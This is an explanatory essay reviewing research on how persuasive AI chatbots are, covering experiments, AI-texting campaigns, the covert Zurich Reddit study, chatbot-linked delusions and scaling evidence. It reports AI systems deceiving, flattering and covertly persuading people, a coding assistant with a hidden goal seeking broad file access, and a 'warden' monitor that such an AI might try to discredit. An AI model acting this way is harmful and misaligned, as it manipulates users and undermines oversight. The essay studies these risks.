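Only two of the 14 characteristics made a clear difference. The lead was 8.7 points among people who started out less favourable to the policy and 3.7 among those who started out more favourable, partly because people who already agree have less room to move. It was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

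This is weak evidence that knowledge protects people from AI, because it measures only how much more the AI persuaded people than humans did. If humans moved both groups by 7 points, the AI moved the less informed group by 14.0 points and the better informed group by 12.4, so knowledge helped a little. But if humans moved the less informed group by 7 points and the better informed group by 8.6, the AI moved both groups by 14.0, and knowledge gave no protection against it.

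Age and gender don't seem to matter much either. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that AI shifted people's opinions in voice conversations even when it wasn't instructed to persuade, and that the effect did not differ significantly between men and women or between age groups.

### Confidence and expertise

Confidence offers some protection, as Jones, Wong and colleagues found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to make things up. After each conversation, the students answered the question again, and the researchers showed them the correct answer.

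The early conversations were about the questions the students had felt surest about, averaging 91% confidence. When the model argued for a wrong answer in the first conversation, 61% of the students gave up a correct one. Only about half of the students began with a disagreement, so the 61% comes from a few dozen people at most.

Across all the disagreements, each extra ten points of initial confidence lowered the odds that the model would persuade someone by about 11%. At that rate, if the model had a 79% chance of persuading someone who was 20% confident, it would still have about a 62% chance with someone who was 90% confident.

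However, the confident students did not necessarily know the answers. The researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong, and the students got 49% right, when guessing would give 50%. Students who described themselves as expert in the subject were no more resistant to persuasion than the others, although a physicist who can explain why an answer is correct should be harder to persuade than a student with a strong hunch. The most resistant people had a high "need for cognition", which means they enjoy thinking hard.

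Other studies disagree on both points. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on investment decisions, participants ranked stocks, and an AI with the same information argued for a different ranking. People who rated their own expertise higher moved less toward the AI's ranking, even though they reported more moral trust in it. The paper suggests that people who know less have fewer grounds for challenging an argument. That is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory, and people can misjudge their own expertise.

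The conflicting evidence on need for cognition comes from the four-week Talk2AI project, which had 770 Italian participants. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) found that people who reported changing their opinion more had a *higher* need for cognition, were more agreeable and extraverted, and trusted AI more. The researchers also recorded education but don't single it out.

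The two findings may be compatible. Someone who enjoys thinking may be quicker to notice a bad argument and also readier to accept a good one. Jones and colleagues made their model argue for many false answers, whereas the Italian participants discussed subjects such as climate change with an assistant designed to make them reflect. The Italians also judged how much they themselves had changed, and reflective people may be more willing to admit changing.

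The word "only" in the Italian study's title overstates the result. Personal traits and other measurements together explained about a third of the variation in reported opinion change (R² = 0.34), which isn't enough to sort people into those who can be persuaded and those who can't.

Musk's expertise is in how AI works and is built, which may not help him much in an argument about something else. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), people played the role of a language model in training for about 15 minutes, which made them less susceptible to persuasion by AI. But neither their prior knowledge of AI nor their trust in it predicted whom the AI would persuade. The training may have helped because it made people think about the model's persuasion just before they encountered it, in which case the benefit could fade.

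Experience with a model helps if people find out when it is wrong. Jones and colleagues gave some participants a model that was always right and others one that was always wrong. When participants saw the correct answers, they followed the accurate model 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. When they didn't, they followed the accurate model 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%. Without feedback, they failed to learn which model to trust, and most questions about politics, relationships or business strategy come without correct answers to check against.

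These studies tested students, members of survey panels and paid volunteers, not heads of AI companies who had publicly predicted that an AI might overturn their own beliefs. Musk may be more resistant than those participants, or he may be overconfident in areas where he is an amateur. An AI could also choose the subject, and nobody is an expert in everything. He therefore has good reason not to assume that he is immune, but that isn't evidence that one conversation could overturn his beliefs.

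### Arguing back

Geoff Tomaino, who studies consumer behaviour at the University of Florida, found that people resist persuasion less when they know they are talking to a machine. His *From People to Prompts* (2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. He told some of them that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever view the person had started with.

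People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people often argue to change the other person's mind, but they don't think an AI has a mind to change, so arguing seems pointless and they mostly listen. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said that it has no real opinions or that its position is fixed in advance.

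This may matter because people who argue back have to think of reasons for their own view, and those reasons could help them keep it. But Tomaino varied what people believed about their partner, not how much they argued, so the belief may also have worked in other ways, for example if people assumed that an AI would be better informed. Also, few people care deeply about when to exercise. Someone whose religion or politics was under attack might argue just as hard with a machine as with a person.

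### Labels, warnings and a second model

Regulators and companies often propose labelling AI messages so that people can be on their guard. Tomaino's results suggest that a label could make people more open to persuasion, but other studies have mostly found that labelling makes little difference. According to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, talking with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracies whether or not they recognised that it was an AI. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a study in which a message still persuaded people who had learned that an AI wrote it and tailored it to their personality.

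Warnings that the AI may be wrong or biased don't seem to help much more. Jones and colleagues told participants in their first experiment that the adviser might not always be correct and asked them to think critically. After giving students four wrong answers in a row, each followed by the correct answer, the model still persuaded 61% of them on a question they were unsure about. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. In Salvi and colleagues' book-shopping experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made no clear difference. With all five models, people still chose sponsored books well over the 20% of the time expected by chance.

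One likely reason is that a general warning doesn't help people tell which claims are false, and they are bad at noticing them on their own. A reader who distrusts everything the AI writes also loses the benefit of its accurate information. A warning might work better if it came during the conversation and pointed out what the AI was doing.

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested such a system. A second model, the "warden", reads the conversation as it happens and can send the user private advice, but it can't block or change any messages. In the study, 120 people made decisions in role-played scenarios with an AI that was sometimes helpful and sometimes had a hidden goal. For example, a dishonest broker pushed a fund with a high fee.

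People did what the dishonest AI wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. In a scenario where a coding assistant tried to get access to the user's whole home directory, the warden lowered the assistant's success rate by 39 percentage points. That scenario bears more directly than most persuasion research on whether an AI could talk its way past human control, though the participants had little to lose.

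The warden also made people follow good advice from honest assistants 8.6 percentage points less often, partly because it misclassified ordinary discussion of job candidates as manipulation. It was least effective in the hiring scenario, where it lowered the dishonest AI's success rate by 19 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

Even so, the warden worked much better than labels have. It was also a weaker model than the AI it was watching, so a warden may not need to be as capable as the persuader. However, the dishonest AI never saw the warden's advice, so it couldn't respond to it. An AI that knew about the warden could try to discredit it in advance.

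### Delusions during chatbot use

The cases closest to Musk's slang are probably those of people whose delusions grew while they were using a chatbot. A delusion is a belief that someone keeps despite contrary evidence, and it is a common symptom of psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality. The media call these cases "AI psychosis", although this isn't an established diagnosis. The chatbot usually agreed with the person and elaborated on what they already believed, whereas in most persuasion experiments the AI argues for a view that the person doesn't yet hold.

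Researchers have searched the records of two hospital systems for such cases. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports 28 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Aarhus University's *New research* describes 38 patients in Denmark whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their mental illness, most often by strengthening delusions. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that the Danish researchers searched more than ten million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings.

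The largest figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania.

| Group | What the figure covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt, December 2022 to April 2026 | Psychosis that worsened with chatbot use | 0.013% |
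| Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Central Denmark, September 2022 to June 2025 | Any apparent harm to mental health from chatbot use | 0.07% |
| ChatGPT's weekly users, October 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | 0.07% |

The two 0.07% figures measure different things, so the match is a coincidence. The hospital searches could find only cases where staff had recorded a patient's chatbot use, so they probably missed many. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, calls its cases "the tip of the iceberg".

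OpenAI's estimate could be too high because it includes false alarms. If 2 users in 10,000 had such an emergency, and OpenAI's system detected them all but wrongly flagged another 5, OpenAI would report 0.07% even though most of the people flagged had no emergency. If the estimate is right, it amounts to about 490,000 of the more than 700 million weekly users that Jones and colleagues cite. But in any group that large, some people will be psychotic or manic in a given week whether or not they use a chatbot.

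It is even harder to tell whether the chatbots caused the illness. Someone who is becoming psychotic may stop sleeping, withdraw from friends and spend the night talking to a chatbot, so heavy use can be a result of the illness. Among the 28 Vanderbilt patients, Bergson and colleagues judged that chatbot use had amplified existing symptoms in 18. In six, the AI had become the subject of the delusion. Only three seemed to have developed new symptoms after being healthy. Most of the 28 had a psychiatric history, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication before.

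On the other hand, 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among patients with psychotic disorders who used AI harmlessly. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. A chatbot that confirms a strange new idea then might turn it into a firm belief, whereas a friend would have expressed doubt. Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. The timing fits this explanation, but by then many more people were also using chatbots, and staff had more reason to ask about them.

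Individual case reports have the same problem. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. They don't consider the chatbot the primary cause, since he had taken a substance that can trigger mania. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. When she arrived at hospital, she also had a fever and had not slept for a week.

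Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's existing vulnerability and intensive use combine with the chatbot's flattery and errors to contribute to psychosis. The hypothesis is reasonable but has barely been tested. Of the seven articles on the subject in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, six were conceptual and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users. *The Parallel Consultation*, another review, concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Researchers could learn more by following people at high risk over time and using their chat logs to check whether the flattery comes before the symptoms.

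Whatever the cause, these changes usually take much longer than one conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who had shown signs of delusion while using chatbots. One of them died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 20,600 messages and 250 conversations per person. Some people exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were flattering or overly agreeable, and over a third described the user or their ideas as highly significant.

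Many of the 19 came from a support group, and people whose delusions developed quickly may be less likely to join one or to have long logs to share. But clinical accounts also suggest that delusions develop gradually. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a minority of users drift toward delusions over days or weeks, and the danger "rarely appears at a single tipping point". The girl in Aquilina's report had exchanged thousands of messages with her chatbot over three months. In cases like these, the chatbot had hundreds of chances to influence the person, although people now say that an AI has "one-shotted" them.

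The usual persuasion experiment would miss these vulnerable people because it includes too few of them and its conversations are too short. If OpenAI's 0.07% is a rough guide to how common they are, the contest's 6,923 participants included about five. A typical conversation in the contest lasted a quarter of an hour.

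## Persuasion outside experiments

In nearly all of these experiments, people had agreed to a conversation before the persuader wrote a word. Musk's "so many people" depends on what happens without that agreement. An AI then has to reach people, get a reply and keep their attention before it can change their view, and the new view has to last until it matters, for example until election day. The number of people it affects is

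people reached × share who reply × share who stay × share who change their view × share whose new view lasts.

Outside experiments, an AI can persuade only people who reply, stay in the conversation and change their view, so if any one of these shares is small, the overall share persuaded is small too. Most experiments measure only the share who change their view, because nearly all participants reply and stay when they are paid.

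### From a text message to a changed mind

During the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used AI chatbots to text back and forth with voters. In one campaign, 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), cited by Tadepalli.

Figures for the later steps come from elsewhere. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), some participants talked once to a chatbot that openly argued against their view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The share who switched to the chatbot's side was 21 percentage points higher than among people who had a neutral chat. In the contest with skilled humans, 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months.

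| Step | Share | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign texts them | – | 100,000 |
| They reply | 1.7% | 1,700 |
| They stay for an hour or more | 10–20% | 170–340 |
| They change sides | 21% | 36–71 |
| They still hold the new view months later | 14% | 5–10 |

The last two rows are rough guesses. People who left early may have changed their minds too, and applying the 21% to everyone who replied gives about 360. But few Americans have firm views on a basic income, so 21% is probably too high for a choice between two candidates. The last row also matters little to a campaign that texts people a week before they vote.

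Even if the AI persuaded everyone who replied, it would win over only 1,700 people, or 1.7% of those the campaign texted. To persuade more, it would have to get more people to reply. A more capable AI might manage this, since getting a stranger to answer also takes persuasion. These campaigns barely tested that ability. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), the Republican strategist Eric Wilson explains that a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over once someone answers.

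Other attempts to start conversations had similarly low response rates. Before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Researchers at Yale ran Facebook advertisements that offered people $1 to talk about politics with an AI. Of about 8,000 people who got the advertisement, 73 exchanged at least two turns with the AI, according to an August 2026 report in the journal *Science*, recounted by the Chinese site Huxiu in *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026).

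| Attempt | Reached | Responded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm campaign cited by Tadepalli | – | – | 1.7% |
| Wisconsin court election | 1.1 million voters | Over 10,000 | About 0.9% |
| Yale's Facebook advertisements | About 8,000 people | 73 | 0.9% |

Companies that sell the technology give higher figures. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, an AI texting firm, told Javaid that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But he also said the firm's 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000–30,000 conversations, about one per hundred texts. Both statements could be true if the firm texted each person five to ten times. In *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026), Andrew Missey, who builds such tools, writes that the hard part of texting 100,000 people is handling the 20,000 replies, nearly twelve times as many as the 1.7%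 rate would produce.

Text messaging itself may be part of the problem. One woman in Cleveland told Javaid that she gets up to five political texts a day and finds them "super, super annoying" because she can't tell who sends them. Jessica Alter, who runs a nonprofit that helps Democrats with technology, doubts that AI can "rescue channels that people already hate".

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, generalises from this problem in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks the difficulty of getting people's attention will limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. The response rates support him where an AI approaches strangers, but they are less relevant where people come to the AI themselves.

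### What the midterms can show

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked in practice, its effects should have been visible in the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans, who accounted for about 90% of that spending, lost badly. The campaigns acknowledged that the advertisements weren't very effective. Tadepalli also reasons that if AI had won voters over late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

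The polling error can't isolate the effect of AI. The Democrats could beat the polls by four points because of turnout, unrepresentative samples and other factors alone, or because those factors produced a five-point error in their favour while AI gained the Republicans one point. Any voters whom AI persuaded before the final polls would also have told pollsters their new preference, so their change of mind would not appear as an error.

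AI-generated advertisements are also a poor stand-in for persuasive AI. Software may have made the pictures or written the script, but the viewer can't argue with the advertisement. Much other Republican use of AI did not involve persuading anyone. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes tools that poll simulated voters and predict how the public will react to events. Some Democrats, however, used AI to talk to voters. CBS News describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" but had chatbots text voters. So the party that spent more on AI advertisements may not be the one whose AI had more conversations with voters.

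The results count against very large effects. If AI had given Republicans ten extra points, a four-point polling miss in the other direction would be hard to explain. But the text campaign suggests an effect far too small to see in an election result. At most 340 of every 100,000 targeted voters had a long conversation, so even if all of them had switched parties, the margin would have moved by less than 0.7 points.

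A campaign could measure the effect of its AI texts quite easily by withholding them from a random tenth of its target voters and surveying both groups just before the election. The survey would have to include people who ignored the texts, because those who reply are probably already more interested in politics.

### Influence operations

Foreign governments have strong motives to use persuasive AI and fewer scruples than most campaigns. Yet in OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far content spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because, according to Tadepalli, nobody else was replying.

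This is good evidence that those operations failed to reach people. It is much weaker evidence about whether an AI could have persuaded the people it reached, and the 2024 report predates the models that beat expert persuaders. OpenAI could also report only the operations it had found, and an operation may attract little notice either because it is small or because it is well hidden.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China. Tadepalli also doubts that a post from an unknown account ever changed anyone's mind on this. He is probably right about single posts, but people mostly notice the clumsy fakes, and anyone persuaded by a convincing one would think they had talked to a person.

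### The covert experiment on Reddit

In a 2025 experiment, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posed as ordinary users and, according to Linch, changed people's minds more often than about 98% of real users did.

The forum's members had not agreed to take part, and the AI deceived them by posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Members who responded to these stories may have shared painful experiences of their own with someone who did not exist. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash and did not publish it, so there is no full paper that other scientists could use to check how the researchers chose the discussions or calculated the ranking.

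OpenAI had already run a more ethical test with arguments from the same forum. Its models wrote replies to forum posts, and paid raters compared them with human users' replies. GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile, which on a bell curve is 0.8 standard deviations above the average. The covert accounts' 98th percentile is 2.1 above, so they did better by about 1.3 standard deviations. Linch thinks this suggests that laboratory tests underestimate what models can do, partly because researchers normally forbid the kind of lying a real manipulator would use.

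That may be true, but the two tests measured different things. OpenAI's raters judged how persuasive an argument seemed, while the Zurich team counted people who said their view had changed. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI's method because earlier research found that such judgements rarely match an argument's actual effect. The gap could come from the lies, the live setting or the different measure.

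The Zurich experiment is some of the little evidence that AI can change the minds of people who never signed up for a study. However, those people had asked strangers to argue with them, so the AI did not have to win their attention. Few people post their opinions on a forum because they want to be persuaded otherwise.

### Real elections and the cost of a vote

The Zurich team had no control over who read its arguments. In the 2025 *Nature* study mentioned earlier, Lin and colleagues ran controlled experiments on whom people would vote for in a coming national election, a subject people care about much more than most policies. Two months before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AIhub, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot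 moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward him. AIhub describes the larger shift as roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points in studies of 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. David Rand, one of the researchers, called this "a shockingly large effect". Perhaps Americans had already heard so much about Trump that a few minutes of conversation could add little. On legalising psychedelics, a less familiar issue in America, opinions shifted by 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine, compared with about 4.5 points for a typical professional video advertisement on a policy.

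These results weaken one of Tadepalli's explanations, that participants in experiments don't hold their beliefs very strongly. Many people have strong beliefs about a presidential candidate, and the chatbots still changed their views a little. But the researchers recruited participants to talk to the chatbots, so the study can't show how many voters would do so otherwise.

Chen and colleagues tried to include that step by estimating what it costs to persuade one voter. They first compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at public colleges. The chatbot moved people 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video moved them 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. In a second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements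 on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

They then simulated the cost of reaching people, which came to $48–74 per persuaded voter with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. (*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published version gives $48–75.) In the first experiment, both methods raised support by about 13 percentage points. At that rate, the chatbot cost is roughly $6–10 per conversation.

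A lower price does not help much if a campaign runs out of people to talk to. Suppose it used Facebook advertisements like the ones from Yale, with 73 conversations for every 8,000 people reached, and each conversation had a 13% chance of persuading someone. To persuade 10,000 voters, it would have to reach

10,000 / (73/8,000 × 0.13) ≈ 8.4 million people.

Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that campaigns can expand traditional methods much more easily, since a television advertisement doesn't need the viewer to answer.

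The estimate uses older models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer ones outperform campaign advertisements. If a newer model persuaded twice as many people per conversation, the cost would fall to $24–37 and the campaign would need to reach only 4.2 million people. Getting twice as many people to reply would help just as much.

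### People who come to the chatbot themselves

More than a billion people already use chatbots by choice, so whoever controls what a chatbot tells them can reach them without sending texts. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a June 2026 Pew survey that found about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May survey of 1,892 people in which 15% of voters planned to get political information from chatbots.

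The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one such voter, who asked Claude about the Los Angeles mayoral primary. She wanted to stop the Republican candidate, Spencer Pratt, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman. The advice may have decided her vote, but it served a goal she already had.

Politics is still a small part of what people discuss with AI. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. A small share of conversations can still involve many people. If election questions were spread evenly, someone who had 100 conversations during a campaign would have a 40% chance of asking at least one. But people who follow politics probably ask most of them, and they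 tend to be the hardest to persuade.

A chatbot could also bring up politics unprompted. In Science News, Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, imagines someone asking a chatbot about dinner and being told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. A far less subtle case occurred in May 2025, when users quickly noticed Musk's chatbot, Grok, inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

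Candidates can also influence chatbots' answers through their own websites. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a test in which chatbots repeatedly cited the website of Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, because his pages were detailed and clearly labelled. If a campaign can get its wording into the answers this way, it reaches voters when they ask.

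Models seem to use persuasive techniques all the time, whether or not anyone has told them to. Poungpeth and colleagues found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies from models, compared with 63.4% of human comments on Reddit. But their list includes logical argument and encouragement, so nearly any helpful answer would count. Their count also doesn't measure whether everyday replies change people's views. Velez and colleagues ran the most direct test of that.

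### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot with the features of a commercial one, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it. Everyone had the ordinary version for the first four weeks. The researchers then randomly gave some people a version with hidden instructions. For eight weeks, it argued against each person's view of a universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The others kept the ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

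The open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as hidden persuasion (0.034). In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion would have moved an estimated 1% of votes (interval −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points), compared with 21% for the open conversation.

One reason for the difference is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up a basic income. After five weeks, it had done so with only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then put an economic news story and some suggested economic questions on everyone's home page, but by the end 40% had still never encountered the subject. They had chosen a basic income because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. Abortion, by comparison, came up in only 0.04% of conversations.

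Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations on people who got at least one hidden argument. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings got 2.4 times as many hidden arguments as those with the fewest, but their views did not change more. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about a basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

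Timing also made the hidden version look weaker, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people had last seen a hidden argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14 standard deviations. That is still only two fifths of the open conversation's effect, and the estimate is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign when openings occurred.

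People exposed to the hidden persuasion were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them. They used it about as much as the others during the study, but were less willing to keep using it afterwards or recommend it. A company whose chatbot pushed harder might lose more customers, even if it persuaded more people.

The experiment tested only one restrained instruction, and participants knew they were in a study. A company could also train a model to persuade, slant its sources, or keep trying to persuade users for years. On the other hand, the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and it is easier to change people's minds about a basic income than about which party to choose. Even an effect this small could decide a close election if the chatbot had enough users.

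The same study also suggests that chatbots persuade more effectively when they wait for people to raise the subject themselves. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly took a favourable view with some and a balanced view with others. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments about a basic income, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Someone who asks a chatbot which candidate has the better economic plan is in a similar position, though unpaid. Rand warns in Futurism that companies could "put a thumb on the scale" in such conversations. Outside researchers could check for this by regularly asking each chatbot the same political questions and seeing whether its answers begin to favour one side.

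## Whether a superintelligence would be far more persuasive

Musk was writing about future models, so his forecast also depends on how much more persuasive AI gets as it becomes more capable. Researchers have compared bigger models with smaller ones and newer models with older ones, and found fairly modest gains in persuasiveness. Several writers still expect AI to become far more persuasive than any human.

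### Bigger models

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) related the persuasive effect of 24 language models to their number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. The smallest model had 70 million parameters. The researchers assumed 300 billion for each of the two most advanced models, whose developers keep the number secret. In April and May 2024, 25,982 Americans gave their opinion on one of ten policy issues, some of them after reading a message of 150 to 250 words that argued for one side and was written by one of the models or by human researchers.

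If N is the number of parameters and ln the natural logarithm, a message moved people by about

5.77 + 1.26 × ln(N / 37.9 billion) percentage points.

A model of 37.9 billion parameters, the average in the study, therefore had an effect of 5.77 points. Making a model ten times bigger adds 1.26 × ln 10 ≈ 2.9 points, whatever its original size. Going from 3 billion parameters to 30 billion gains as much as going from 30 billion to 300 billion, although the second step adds ten times as many parameters. By this formula, a model would have to be about 2,800 times bigger than the largest in the study to have an effect ten points greater.

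A logarithm never stops rising, though. For a model of 30 trillion parameters, a hundred times the assumed maximum, the formula gives 5.8 extra points. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried curves that flatten out, and the best-fitting one gives only 1.25 extra points. When they used each curve to predict a model left out of the calculation, the average errors were 1.47 and 1.40. The two curves therefore fit existing models about equally well, but their predictions for the larger model differ almost fivefold.

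Bigger models may have done better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. Once the researchers controlled for this, size mattered much less. The best models of 2024 already had perfect scores for coherence, so they couldn't gain more from it. But this analysis was exploratory and can't establish the cause. It is also weak evidence about superintelligence, because a model that is already coherent might become more persuasive than every human through some other skill.

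The preprint of this study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), put the ceiling for such messages at about 12 points, but said it could be higher for models trained to persuade. In the 2026 contest, AI moved people by about 13 points in conversation, and the *Levers* study estimated 15.9 points for its best combinations of model, training and instructions. The comparison is rough because the issues and participants differed, but it suggests how a forecast based on size alone can go wrong, because developers can also change the format and the training. In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a change in post-training could matter more than a hundredfold increase in computing power.

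### Newer and more capable models

Size is only a rough guide to intelligence, so comparing models of different ability is more useful. Chen and colleagues, whose 2026 benchmark found that AI now outperforms campaign advertisements, ran one experiment in August 2025 and another that November, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had released newer models. In each experiment, they measured how much a chatbot raised the share of people who took its side.

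The raw results of the two experiments aren't comparable, because in the second one the chatbots argued only against people's existing views. But both experiments tested xAI's Grok 4, so the other chatbots' results can be compared with its results in each.

| Older and newer model | Lead over Grok 4, minimum wage (pp) | Lead over Grok 4, immigration (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2, then 6.0 | 3.6, then 7.3 |
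| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | −1.0, then 3.8 | 0.2, then 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 1.4, then 2.9 | 2.1, then 3.2 |

All three developers' newer models did one to five points better against Grok 4 than their older models did. For the minimum wage, the margin of error on each gain is roughly ±5 points, and all the gains depend on the same Grok results. The table is therefore weak evidence of progress and can't establish how fast it is.

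Grok 4's results are a reason not to equate intelligence with persuasiveness. It scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, about twice the score of OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier. Yet Grok was the least persuasive model overall in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments.

The ranking also depended on the instructions. GPT-5's effect was 20.4 points when the researchers just told it to persuade, but 11.0 when they told it to rely on information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with the information instruction. That instruction had worked best in the *Levers* study, and every model received it in the 2026 contest's policy conversations. The contest may therefore have underestimated OpenAI's newer model. Researchers could also underestimate a future model, since they won't know in advance which instruction suits it.

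The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, makes the clearest claim that more capable models are more persuasive. Its report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "strong positive correlation" between a model's general capability and its success at persuading people. The correlation comes from the laboratory's earlier experiment on nine controversial topics, which the report summarises without giving the size of the correlation.

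The same report's new experiments, in which ten models tried to persuade another AI, did not show this link. The models tried to reverse the listener's attitude in one task and to change how it would vote in the other. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest success rate in the first task (82.2%) and the highest in the second (94.4%). The models' rankings in the two tasks correlate at only about 0.1. A ByteDance model with 36 billion parameters succeeded in 91.7% of the voting attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded in 65.3%.

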